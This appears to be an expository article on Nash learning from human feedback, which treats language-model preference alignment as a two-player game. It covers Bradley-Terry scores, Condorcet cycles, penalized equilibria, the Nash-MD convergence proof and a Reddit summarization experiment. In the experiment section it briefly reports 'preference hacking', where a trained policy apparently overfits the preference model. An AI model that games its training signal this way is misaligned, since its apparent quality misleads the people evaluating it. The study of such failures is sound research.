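# Aligning language models from pairwise preferences as an equilibrium problem: zero-sum and general-sum games

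## How pairwise preferences define a game

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. The most common method converts the comparisons into a numerical score for every response, then trains the model to produce high-scoring ones. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving out the scores. They treated training as a game between two language models, with the game's equilibrium as the goal of training. Each model's payoff increases with how often the judge prefers its response.

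The original preference game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, and much of what can be proved about it depends on this property. Newer proposals let one player move first, add more players, give the players different aims, or replace the average result with a measure that weighs bad outcomes more heavily. These changes generally make the game no longer zero-sum, so some of the original proofs may not hold.

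### From comparisons to scores

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each response y a probability π(y | x). This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces in sequence. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which has usually already been trained to imitate example answers by experts. When the prompt is fixed, π(y | x) can be written π(y).

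A preference model is a function P(y beats y') that gives the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y'. For a population of judges, it is the share of the population that prefers y. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, then

P(y beats y') + P(y' beats y) = 1,

and a response scores 1/2 against itself.

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to express such probabilities through scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to its later formulation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each response has one score r(y), and

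P(y beats y') = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y')) = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. A difference of zero gives each response an even chance of winning, and a difference of log 9, about 2.2, gives the higher-scoring response a 90 percent chance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also gives a behavioral justification for the formula. Suppose a judge perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the judge's choice probabilities match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

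Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the scores in two steps. Engineers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(y), by looking for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. They then adjust the policy π to maximize

(average of r(y) over responses from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and β is the penalty strength. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In words: draw a response from the new policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and average over all draws. As a formula,

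KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 1/2 each, a policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37, and a policy that always produces the same one of the two has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The divergence is infinite if a policy can produce a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. With this penalty, the best policy π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). As β approaches zero, almost all the probability moves to the response with the highest score.

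### A cycle that no scores can represent

Scores put responses in a single order, but a group's preferences may not fit any such order. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. One third of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the remaining third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three groups place A above B, so A beats B with probability 2/3. Similarly, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The group's preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though each individual's ranking is consistent.

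No scores can reproduce these majorities, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which together imply r(A) > r(A). The contradiction does not depend on the logistic formula, so changing the formula would not remove it. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no pair ties and the preferences contain no cycle, there are scores that agree with every majority.

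The Bradley-Terry model is even more restrictive. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of at least 1/2, then A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by counting free parameters. A full table of preferences among n responses contains n(n−1)/2 independent probabilities, but n scores give only n−1 independent differences. For 100 responses, those counts are 4,950 and 99.

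With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, according to a theorem in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Voting theorists call this average the Borda score. In the three-way cycle, if the comparisons sample the responses equally often, all Borda scores are equal, and so are the fitted scores. The reward model therefore predicts that each response in a pair wins with probability 1/2, when in fact one of them wins with probability 2/3. Training on these equal scores leaves the policy unchanged.

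A preference model that takes both responses as input avoids the problem because it can assign each pair its own probability. One such model, the General Preference Model, replaces the difference of two scores with a joint score s(y, y') that changes sign when the responses are swapped. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that this joint score allows cyclic preferences.

How often cycles arise depends on how much judges disagree. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three judges who rank at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof allows some responses to be better than others, but it assumes that judges rank independently and that the gap in quality between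 responses stays bounded. It therefore applies best to prompts with many comparable answers. Whether real judgments are cyclic has to be tested with data.

### Two players, one payoff table

The preference game has two players, and each chooses a policy. The first player's payoff is the win rate of its policy π against the other player's policy π', that is, the probability that the judge prefers a response from π to a response from π':

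P(π beats π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) P(y beats y') π'(y').

The second player receives P(π' beats π), which equals 1 − P(π beats π'). The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes the sum zero without changing how the players should act. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Win rates do not always rank policies, so a set of policies may have none that beats all the others. Munos and colleagues show that policies can form a cycle even when the responses are perfectly ordered. In their example, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and a judge always prefers the larger number. Each of three policies picks among three numbers with equal probability: the first picks 2, 4 or 9, the second picks 1, 6 or 8, and the third picks 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats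 the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings.

For responses A, B and C from Condorcet's example, the first player's payoffs are as follows.

| First player's response | Opponent gives A | Opponent gives B | Opponent gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No single response can be an equilibrium. Against an opponent who always gives A, the best reply is C; against C it is B; against B it is A. The players have to mix. Let the first player give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Reading down the columns, and using a + b + c = 1, its win rates are

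- against A: a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3 = 1/2 + (c − b)/6
- against B: 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3 = 1/2 + (a − c)/6
- against C: a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2 = 1/2 + (b − a)/6

The three terms in brackets add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative. An opponent who knows the policy can then choose the response with the negative term and win more than half the time. The policy's worst-case win rate reaches 1/2 only when all three terms are zero, which requires a = b = c = 1/3. Every reply wins half the time against this uniform policy, so if both players use it, neither has a reason to change, and it is the equilibrium.

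The same calculation works for uneven cycles. Suppose A beats B with probability 1/2 + u, B beats C with probability 1/2 + v, and C beats A with probability 1/2 + w, where u, v and w are positive. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio v : w : u, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The two methods can react very differently to such a population, as a near-tie described by Munos and colleagues shows. Each of three groups has one firm opinion and is otherwise indifferent: the first prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A. If the groups make up 32, 34 and 34 percent of the population, the margins u, v and w are 0.16, 0.17 and 0.17, and the equilibrium gives A and B 34 percent each and C 32 percent. Reward training without a penalty would always give B, because B has a slightly higher Borda score. If the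 first group became slightly larger than the other two, reward training would switch entirely to A, while the equilibrium would move by only a few percentage points. Munos and colleagues think the equilibrium's spread of responses better reflects a divided population. That is partly a value judgment, since each user still sees a single response, drawn at random.

### The minimax theorem and the 50 percent guarantee

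The calculation for three responses is a special case of a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. Applied to the preference game with finitely many responses, it states that

max_π min_π' P(π beats π') = min_π' max_π P(π beats π').

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two values are equal when players can mix responses freely, so moving second gives no advantage. The theorem applies because the win rate is linear in each player's policy and any mixture of two policies is also a policy.

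The common value must be 1/2, as a short argument shows. An opponent can always copy π, which holds the first player to 1/2, so the left side is at most 1/2. The first player can likewise copy π', so the right side is at least 1/2. The two sides are equal, so both are 1/2. There is therefore a policy π* with

P(π* beats π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'.

Every equilibrium policy has this property. No policy could have a stronger one, because every policy ties with its own copy.

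The guarantee holds only on average. In the cycle above, the uniform policy wins half the time against an opponent who always gives C, but when it draws A, it loses with probability 2/3. The guarantee is also relative to the judge and the available responses. If all the available responses are poor, the equilibrium policy will still give poor responses. Errors in the preference model also carry over into the equilibrium.

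Voting theorists knew this solution long before language models existed. If voters replace judges and candidates replace responses, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidates. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, connected maximal lotteries to language-model training and showed that the connection still holds when indifferent judges choose at random. Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile arrived at the same solution and called it the "von Neumann winner", as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) recounts. Adding an exact duplicate of a response can change a Borda ranking, but it changes the maximal lottery only in how the duplicates share their probability. This matters because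 language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still shift the lottery.

### When the game selects a single response

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the solution to the game without a penalty is to always give the highest-scoring response. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called low, middle and high, whose scores are 0, log 2 and log 9.

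| First player's response | Opponent gives low | Opponent gives middle | Opponent gives high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Middle | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/11 |
| High | 9/10 | 9/11 | 1/2 |

The bottom entry is the largest in every column. This holds for any Bradley-Terry scores, because σ(r(y) − r(y')) increases with r(y) for every y'. The highest-scoring response is therefore the best reply to every opponent, and both players choose it. Reward training without a penalty also selects this response, so the game doesn't change the result under these assumptions.

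That agreement depends on being free to choose any policy. Munos and colleagues restrict the same example to policies that give the low response exactly twice as often as the high one. Among these, the policy that gives the low response with probability 2/3 and the high one with probability 1/3 has the highest average score, log(9)/3 (about 0.73). Always giving the middle response scores only log 2 (about 0.69), but it wins a direct comparison between the two policies with probability 50/99. A KL penalty acts as a soft restriction of this kind, so the penalized game and penalized reward training can differ even when the scores fit the preferences perfectly.

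The game can also have an equilibrium on a single response when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring exact ties, such an equilibrium exists if and only if one response beats every other by a majority, and that it is then the only equilibrium. This holds even if the other responses form a cycle.

Reward training can fail to select such a winner. In another of their examples, two of five judges rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. The game selects C, which beats each rival with probability 3/5. Reward training selects A, which wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, against 60 percent for C. The game's choice is not obviously better here. C is the majority's favorite, but two judges rank it last, whereas A is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues report a result that favors the game. If judges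 have hidden utilities on a common scale and make Bradley-Terry errors, no rule based only on anonymous pairwise votes has a meaningfully better worst case for average satisfaction than the maximal lottery.

### Constant-sum, general-sum and symmetric games

A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, and general-sum if they need not. A game is symmetric if both players have the same options and the payoff for choosing c against c' does not depend on which player chooses c. A game can be constant-sum without being symmetric, and vice versa. In the tables below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

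A penalty kick is constant-sum but not symmetric. The kicker scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way.

| | Dive left | Dive right |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot left | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shoot right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The kicker wants the sides to differ, and the goalkeeper wants them to match. The two payoffs in every cell add up to 1, so the minimax theorem applies. Each player can secure an expected payoff of 1/2 by choosing each side with equal probability.

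Two companies that must pick a file format play a general-sum game. Both gain from compatibility, but each would prefer that they both use its own format.

| | Format X | Format Y |
|---|---|---|
| Format X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Format Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The companies' payoffs add up to 3 in some cells and 0 in others. Agreeing on X and agreeing on Y are both equilibria, but each company's payoff differs between them. This cannot happen in a constant-sum game, where a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

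Two hunters who can either cooperate on a stag or catch a hare alone play a symmetric game that is not constant-sum.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Swapping the hunters leaves the table unchanged. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets nothing.

The preference game is both constant-sum and symmetric. Liu and colleagues show that, as a result, if π and π' form an equilibrium, then so does π paired with a copy of itself, so a single policy can solve the game for both players. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the general-sum setting for any number of players, where each player i has its own payoff function U_i. An equilibrium there still ensures that no player gains by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't guarantee a player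 any minimum payoff when another player changes strategy.

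## Nash learning from human feedback: a constant-sum game with a penalty

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by Munos and colleagues, first trains a preference model on recorded comparisons, then searches for the equilibrium of the game that this model defines. During training, each player also receives a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and because developers may want to stay close to a model they already know to be safe. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique and gives it a simple formula, but it weakens the 50 percent guarantee.

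### The penalized payoff

The first player's payoff in the penalized game is

P_β(π beats π') = P(π beats π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Each player's payoff subtracts a KL penalty for its own departure from the reference policy and adds the opponent's penalty. The penalties cancel when the two payoffs are added, so the sum is still 1. The game also remains symmetric.

Adding the opponent's penalty to a player's payoff does not change how the player should play, because the player does not control the opponent's policy. If only each player's own penalty were subtracted from its payoff, the payoffs would sum to 1 − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π' ‖ π_ref), which varies with the policies. The game would then formally be general-sum, but its best replies and equilibria would be the same. More generally, a general-sum game has the same best replies and equilibria as a constant-sum game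 if the sum of payoffs can be made constant by adding to each player's payoff a term that depends only on the opponent's policy.

With many prompts, the win rate and the penalties are averages over prompts. A policy can answer each prompt differently, so the game splits into a separate game for each prompt, and it is enough to study one.

### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

The win rate is linear in each policy, while the KL divergence is strictly convex: a mixture of two different policies has a smaller divergence from the reference than the two policies have on average. Von Neumann's theorem covers linear payoffs, and Maurice Sion extended it in 1958 to payoffs that curve in this way. The penalized game therefore has an equilibrium policy π*, with

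P_β(π* beats π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'.

If two different policies both had this guarantee, the policy halfway between them would have the average of their win rates against any opponent, but a penalty smaller than the average of theirs. It would therefore score above 1/2 against every opponent, including a copy of itself. That is impossible, because a policy always scores exactly 1/2 against its copy. Without a penalty, this argument fails and there can be many equilibria. For example, if the best response has an exact duplicate, any split of probability between the two is an equilibrium.

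Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness in another way, using a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. A player's gradient lists how much the payoff would rise if the player gave each response slightly more probability. Take any two pairs of policies, (π₁, π₁') and (π₂, π₂'). For each player, multiply the change in the gradient by the change in the policy, and add up the results. The win rates cancel, because P(π beats π') + P(π' beats π) = 1 for every pair. What remains is

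−β [ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + KL(π₁' ‖ π₂') + KL(π₂' ‖ π₁') ],

which is negative unless the two pairs are identical. A game with this property is strictly monotone. Here the preferences contribute nothing to the property, however cyclic they are, and the penalty contributes all of it. If a change to the payoffs stops the win rates from canceling, the penalty has to outweigh whatever is left over.

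### The fixed point

Against a fixed opponent π', a player wants to maximize

Σ_y π(y) P(y beats π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where P(y beats π') is the win rate of the single response y against the opponent's policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the marginal payoff P(y beats π') − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β must be the same for every y. Solving for π gives the best reply:

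π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π') / β ).

In equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to its own copy. Therefore

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y beats π*) / β + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equilibrium raises the probability of responses that do well against the equilibrium policy itself. The policy appears on both sides, so the equation is a fixed-point condition, and finding the solution usually takes an iterative algorithm.

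Economists call this type of equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often, but not always. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that several later algorithms are designed to reach the same fixed point. They replace the average win rate in the formula with a risk-adjusted value.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so P(y beats π*) can differ by at most 1 between two responses. The equilibrium can therefore change the odds between them by a factor of at most exp(1/β). For β = 1, this factor is about 2.7. For β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, it is exp(125), which is too large to matter as a limit in practice.

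### A fixed reward in place of the win rate

The solution of penalized reward training has almost the same form:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y) / β + constant.

The score r(y) stays fixed during training, so this formula gives the answer directly, but the win rate in the Nash formula changes with the policy.

Ideally fitted scores, like Borda scores, rank responses by their average win rate. More precisely, Munos and colleagues prove that these scores correctly predict each response's win rate against the policy that generated the training data. Reward training therefore favors responses with high win rates against that policy, while the game favors those with high win rates against the policy that training is meant to find.

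The scores can therefore depend on which policy generated the responses in the data. Munos and colleagues show that if the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preferences exactly, there is always another policy whose data would lead to different score differences. Engineers who alternate between training the policy and collecting new comparisons would then have to refit the reward model each time. An ideal preference model does not have this problem, because the probability that people prefer y to y' does not depend on how often the pair appears in the data. A real preference model, fitted to limited data, will still be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

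Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the equilibrium is the same as the reward-training solution when a player's payoff for response y against y' is the sum of a term for y and a term for y'. The term for y is then the reward, and the opponent's choice has no effect on which responses are better. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition if the payoff is the log-odds of winning, which equal r(y) − r(y'). Munos and colleagues instead use the probability of winning, which is a nonlinear function of this difference, so a sum of separate terms is only approximate.

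The choice of payoff matters even with two responses. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.4 against any opponent, so with β = 1 the equilibrium odds are exp(0.4) to 1, and the policy chooses A about 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry score difference is log 9, so reward training with β = 1 gives odds of 9 to 1, and the policy chooses A 90 percent of the time. A smaller β in the game would match the reward training result in this example, but with three or more responses no single change to β does so in general. If all scores are close together, the probability that y beats y' is roughly 1/2 + (r(y) − r(y'))/4, and the game with penalty strength β gives nearly the same policy as reward training with penalty strength 4β.

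Koriyama and Liang show that when preferences deviate only slightly from a form that splits, the first step of repeated best replies from the reference policy is very close to reward training, with each response's average payoff against the reference policy as the reward. The cyclic part of the preferences first has an effect at the second step, and for small deviations these two steps capture most of the difference between the methods.

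### What the penalty costs

In the penalized game, the 50 percent guarantee applies to P_β and not to the win rate that a judge would observe. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π* beats π') ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Against the reference policy, the last term is zero, so π* wins at least half the time plus a margin that grows with its distance from the reference. But a policy further from the reference than π* may beat π*.

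In the example with A and B, an opponent that always gives A beats the equilibrium policy 66 percent of the time when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 98 percent of the time and loses to this opponent only 50.7 percent of the time. As β approaches zero, the policy regains the full guarantee that no opponent beats it more than half the time.

Long responses can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a particular 100-token response a probability of 1/2. An opponent that always gives this response has a divergence of 100 log 2, or about 69, from the reference policy. With β = 0.008, the last term in the inequality is about 0.55. The bound then guarantees very little unless π* has also moved far from the reference policy.

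Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how far a policy π is from solving the penalized game by its suboptimality, also known as its exploitability:

1/2 − min_π' P_β(π beats π').

This exploitability is zero for π* and positive for every other policy. Because it includes the penalties, π* can still lose to some opponents under the judge's preferences alone.

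### Three types of people

The earlier near-tie between three groups, with 32, 34 and 34 percent of the population, is one case of a general example from Munos and colleagues, in which the shares depend on a number ε. The group that prefers A to B makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the groups that prefer B to C and C to A each make up 1/3 + ε/2.

On each pair, one type has a firm opinion and the others split evenly, so the preferred response wins with probability 1/2 plus half of that type's share:

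- A beats B with probability 2/3 − ε/2
- B beats C with probability 2/3 + ε/4
- C beats A with probability 2/3 + ε/4

Without a penalty, the rule for uneven cycles applies: each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. That margin is 1/6 + ε/4 for A and for B, and 1/6 − ε/2 for C. The margins add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives the equilibrium

(A, B, C) = (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

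These probabilities change smoothly as ε passes through zero.

Suppose the data for reward training contain all responses equally often. The average win rates are 1/2 − ε/4 for A, 1/2 + ε/4 for B and 1/2 for C, and for small ε the fitted scores are close to −ε, ε and 0. Reward maximization without a penalty therefore switches from always giving A to always giving B when ε changes from negative to positive, however small the change.

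The jump occurs because the scores do not depend on the policy. The average score is linear in the policy, so it is highest when all the probability is on the top response, even if that response's lead is tiny. In the game, a policy that always gave B would lose to A about two thirds of the time, which keeps the equilibrium from concentrating on B.

A penalty replaces the jump with a steep but continuous change. The following policies result from β = 0.01 and a reference policy that gives each response probability 1/3.

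| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training, ε = 0.01 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Reward training, ε = −0.01 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Equilibrium, ε = 0.01 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Equilibrium, ε = −0.01 | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Near the tie, reward training changes B's probability by about ε/(3β), so the change grows as the penalty weakens. In the penalized game with this reference policy, the change is at most about 0.75ε for any β.

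### Why repeated best replies can fail

The fixed-point formula suggests a simple algorithm: compute the best reply to the current policy, make it the new policy, and repeat. Koriyama and Liang prove that this converges if the part of the win rate that does not split into separate terms is always smaller than β. In Condorcet's cycle, with its win rates of 2/3, that part is 1/6, so the algorithm is guaranteed to converge for β above 1/6.

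With much smaller values of β, the method can fail. When β = 0.05 and the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium is also uniform. If the starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the best reply gives them 32, 23 and 45 percent, and the best reply to that gives them 14, 45 and 40 percent. Each reply shifts the probabilities too far in response to the previous policy, so the policies move away from the equilibrium.

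Some long-standing methods in game theory find an equilibrium by averaging policies over time. In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies, and in constant-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. Doing this with language models would require storing many past models and sampling from them. Munos and colleagues wanted an algorithm with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

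### Nash-MD, step by step

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a variant of mirror descent, a method for making gradual changes to a probability distribution. A mirror descent step picks the new policy that maximizes

η × (average gain) − KL(new policy ‖ old policy),

where η is the step size. The solution multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(η × its gain) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities can therefore never become negative, and a small η keeps the new policy close to the old one.

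Each round of Nash-MD starts from the current policy π_t and works as follows.

1. Form a geometric mixture m_t of the current policy and the reference policy: m_t(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Compute every response's win rate against this mixture, P(y beats m_t).
3. Take a mirror descent step from the mixture, with these win rates as the gains: π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to m_t(y) exp( η P(y beats m_t) ).

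A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If the current policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference policy gives each 0.5, and the weights are equal, the mixture gives them 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary average would give 0.7 and 0.3.

Written in logarithms, the whole round is

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y beats m_t) + constant.

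The policy moves a little toward the reference and a little toward responses that beat the mixture. In Condorcet's cycle with β = 0.05 and η = 2, the first round changes the policy from 40, 30 and 30 percent to 39, 29 and 31 percent. The distance from the uniform equilibrium then shrinks by roughly 8 percent per round, whereas repeated best replies increase that distance.

Standard mirror descent for this game would use the same penalties but compute the win rates against π_t. Munos and colleagues note that a related mirror descent method also has last-iterate convergence, but its speed depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy, which is extremely small for long texts. The bound for Nash-MD does not depend on this probability.

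### The convergence bound

The proof tracks the divergence of the latest policy from the equilibrium, KL(π* ‖ π_t). Munos and colleagues show that moving from π_t to the mixture changes the divergence in a controlled way:

KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ηβ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − ηβ KL(m_t ‖ π_ref).

A standard result on mirror descent then covers the step from the mixture to the new policy:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ m_t) + η [ P(m_t beats m_t) − P(π* beats m_t) ] + 2η².

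The mixture wins against its own copy half the time, so P(m_t beats m_t) = 1/2. Combining the inequalities and collecting the penalties gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η [ 1/2 − P_β(π* beats m_t) ] + 2η².

The equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent in the penalized game, so the bracket is zero or negative and can be dropped:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

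The proof uses the constant-sum property twice, once to get the score of 1/2 against a copy and once to get the guarantee against every opponent. In a general-sum game, the bracket could be positive, and the proof would fail at that step.

Each round removes a fraction ηβ of the divergence but can add an error of up to 2η². With a constant step size, the bound eventually levels off at 2η/β. This error is a real feature of the algorithm, because a policy that stays the same from one round to the next is a best reply to the mixture, which is slightly different from the policy itself. The step size therefore has to shrink. Munos and colleagues choose η = 2/(β(t+2)) in round t, starting from t = 0. In the first round ηβ = 1, so the mixture is the reference policy, and the inequality gives a divergence of at most 2/β². If the divergence is at most 8/(β²(t+1)) after t rounds, the next round gives

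(t/(t+2)) × 8/(β²(t+1)) + 8/(β²(t+2)²) ≤ 8/(β²(t+2)).

By induction, after T rounds,

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T+1)).

Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound, but halving β quadruples it. For β = 0.008 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 12.5, which still allows two policies to have almost nothing in common. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm stores a separate probability for every response and knows all win rates exactly, which is impossible for a language model because it has far too many possible responses.

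### From the theorem to a language model

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with gradient steps. The current policy writes a response y, the mixture writes a response y', and the preference model estimates P(y beats y'). Training then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) × [ P(y beats y') − 1/2 − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

If the bracket is positive, y becomes more likely. Subtracting 1/2 reduces random noise without changing the average direction.

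The mixture is hard to sample from because its exact probabilities require a sum over all possible responses, so Munos and colleagues mix the models one token at a time. At each position, they average the two models' raw outputs, turn the result into probabilities and draw the next token. The rescaling at each token depends on the preceding text, so the responses do not follow the geometric mixture exactly. Munos and colleagues left the size of the difference for future work.

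They also keep the mixing weight constant, whereas in the theorem it is ηβ = 2/(t+2), which shrinks to zero. With a constant weight, any policy that training converges to is a best reply to its own mixture with the reference policy, which is generally not the equilibrium. A weight of 0 gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 gives training against the fixed reference policy.

The mixture has remained a practical obstacle. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their experiments with Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, because sampling from the mixture was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours.

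### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They used T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with people slightly more often on test data, peaking at about 78 percent, compared with 76 percent for the reward model.

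All policies started from the same model, which had been trained on example summaries and also served as the reference policy. Each policy then trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The 95 percent margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Mixing weight | Preferred to the RLHF model | Preferred to the starting model |
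|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (against the starting model only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The policy with a mixing weight of 0.125 did best. It also beat every other policy in the experiment, both with PaLM 2 as judge and in the penalized game used for training. Small weights generally did better than large ones, but the trend is not clear, since the results drop from 59.8 to 51.9 percent and then rise to 56.1 percent. With one policy per setting, part of this could be chance variation between training runs. Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose parameters were a running average of past parameters. The latest policies from that method won 46.8 and 32.0 percent of comparisons with the RLHF model.

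Training only against the starting model gave the weakest result. Munos and colleagues suggest that this policy may have overfitted to the preference model, a problem they call "preference hacking". Training also failed to find the exact best response to the starting model, which would have the highest penalized score against it of any policy. The policy scored 93.3 percent against the starting model by the training preference model, the lowest of all the trained policies, while the policy with a weight of 0.125 scored 98.6 percent. This is possibly because a weak opponent provides little information once the policy wins almost every comparison.

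Munos and colleagues warn that it is "difficult to establish a fair comparison" between their method and RLHF. The RLHF policy learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, so a difference in the quality of these models could explain part of the result. The penalty strengths also differed, at 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game. The best policy's lead over RLHF was larger in the penalized game it trained on, where it scored 76.9 percent, than with PaLM 2 as judge. Munos and colleagues say they aimed to show that the method works on a language model, and they did not tune each algorithm for its best performance. Zeng and colleagues still cite the 59.8 percent figure in their 2026 tutorial and describe the harder optimization problem as the method's main drawback.

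The experiment also provides little evidence about cyclic preferences, the main reason for using a game. One policy beat all the others, so choosing among these policies did not require an equilibrium that mixes several of them.

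## Self-play: why one policy can play both sides

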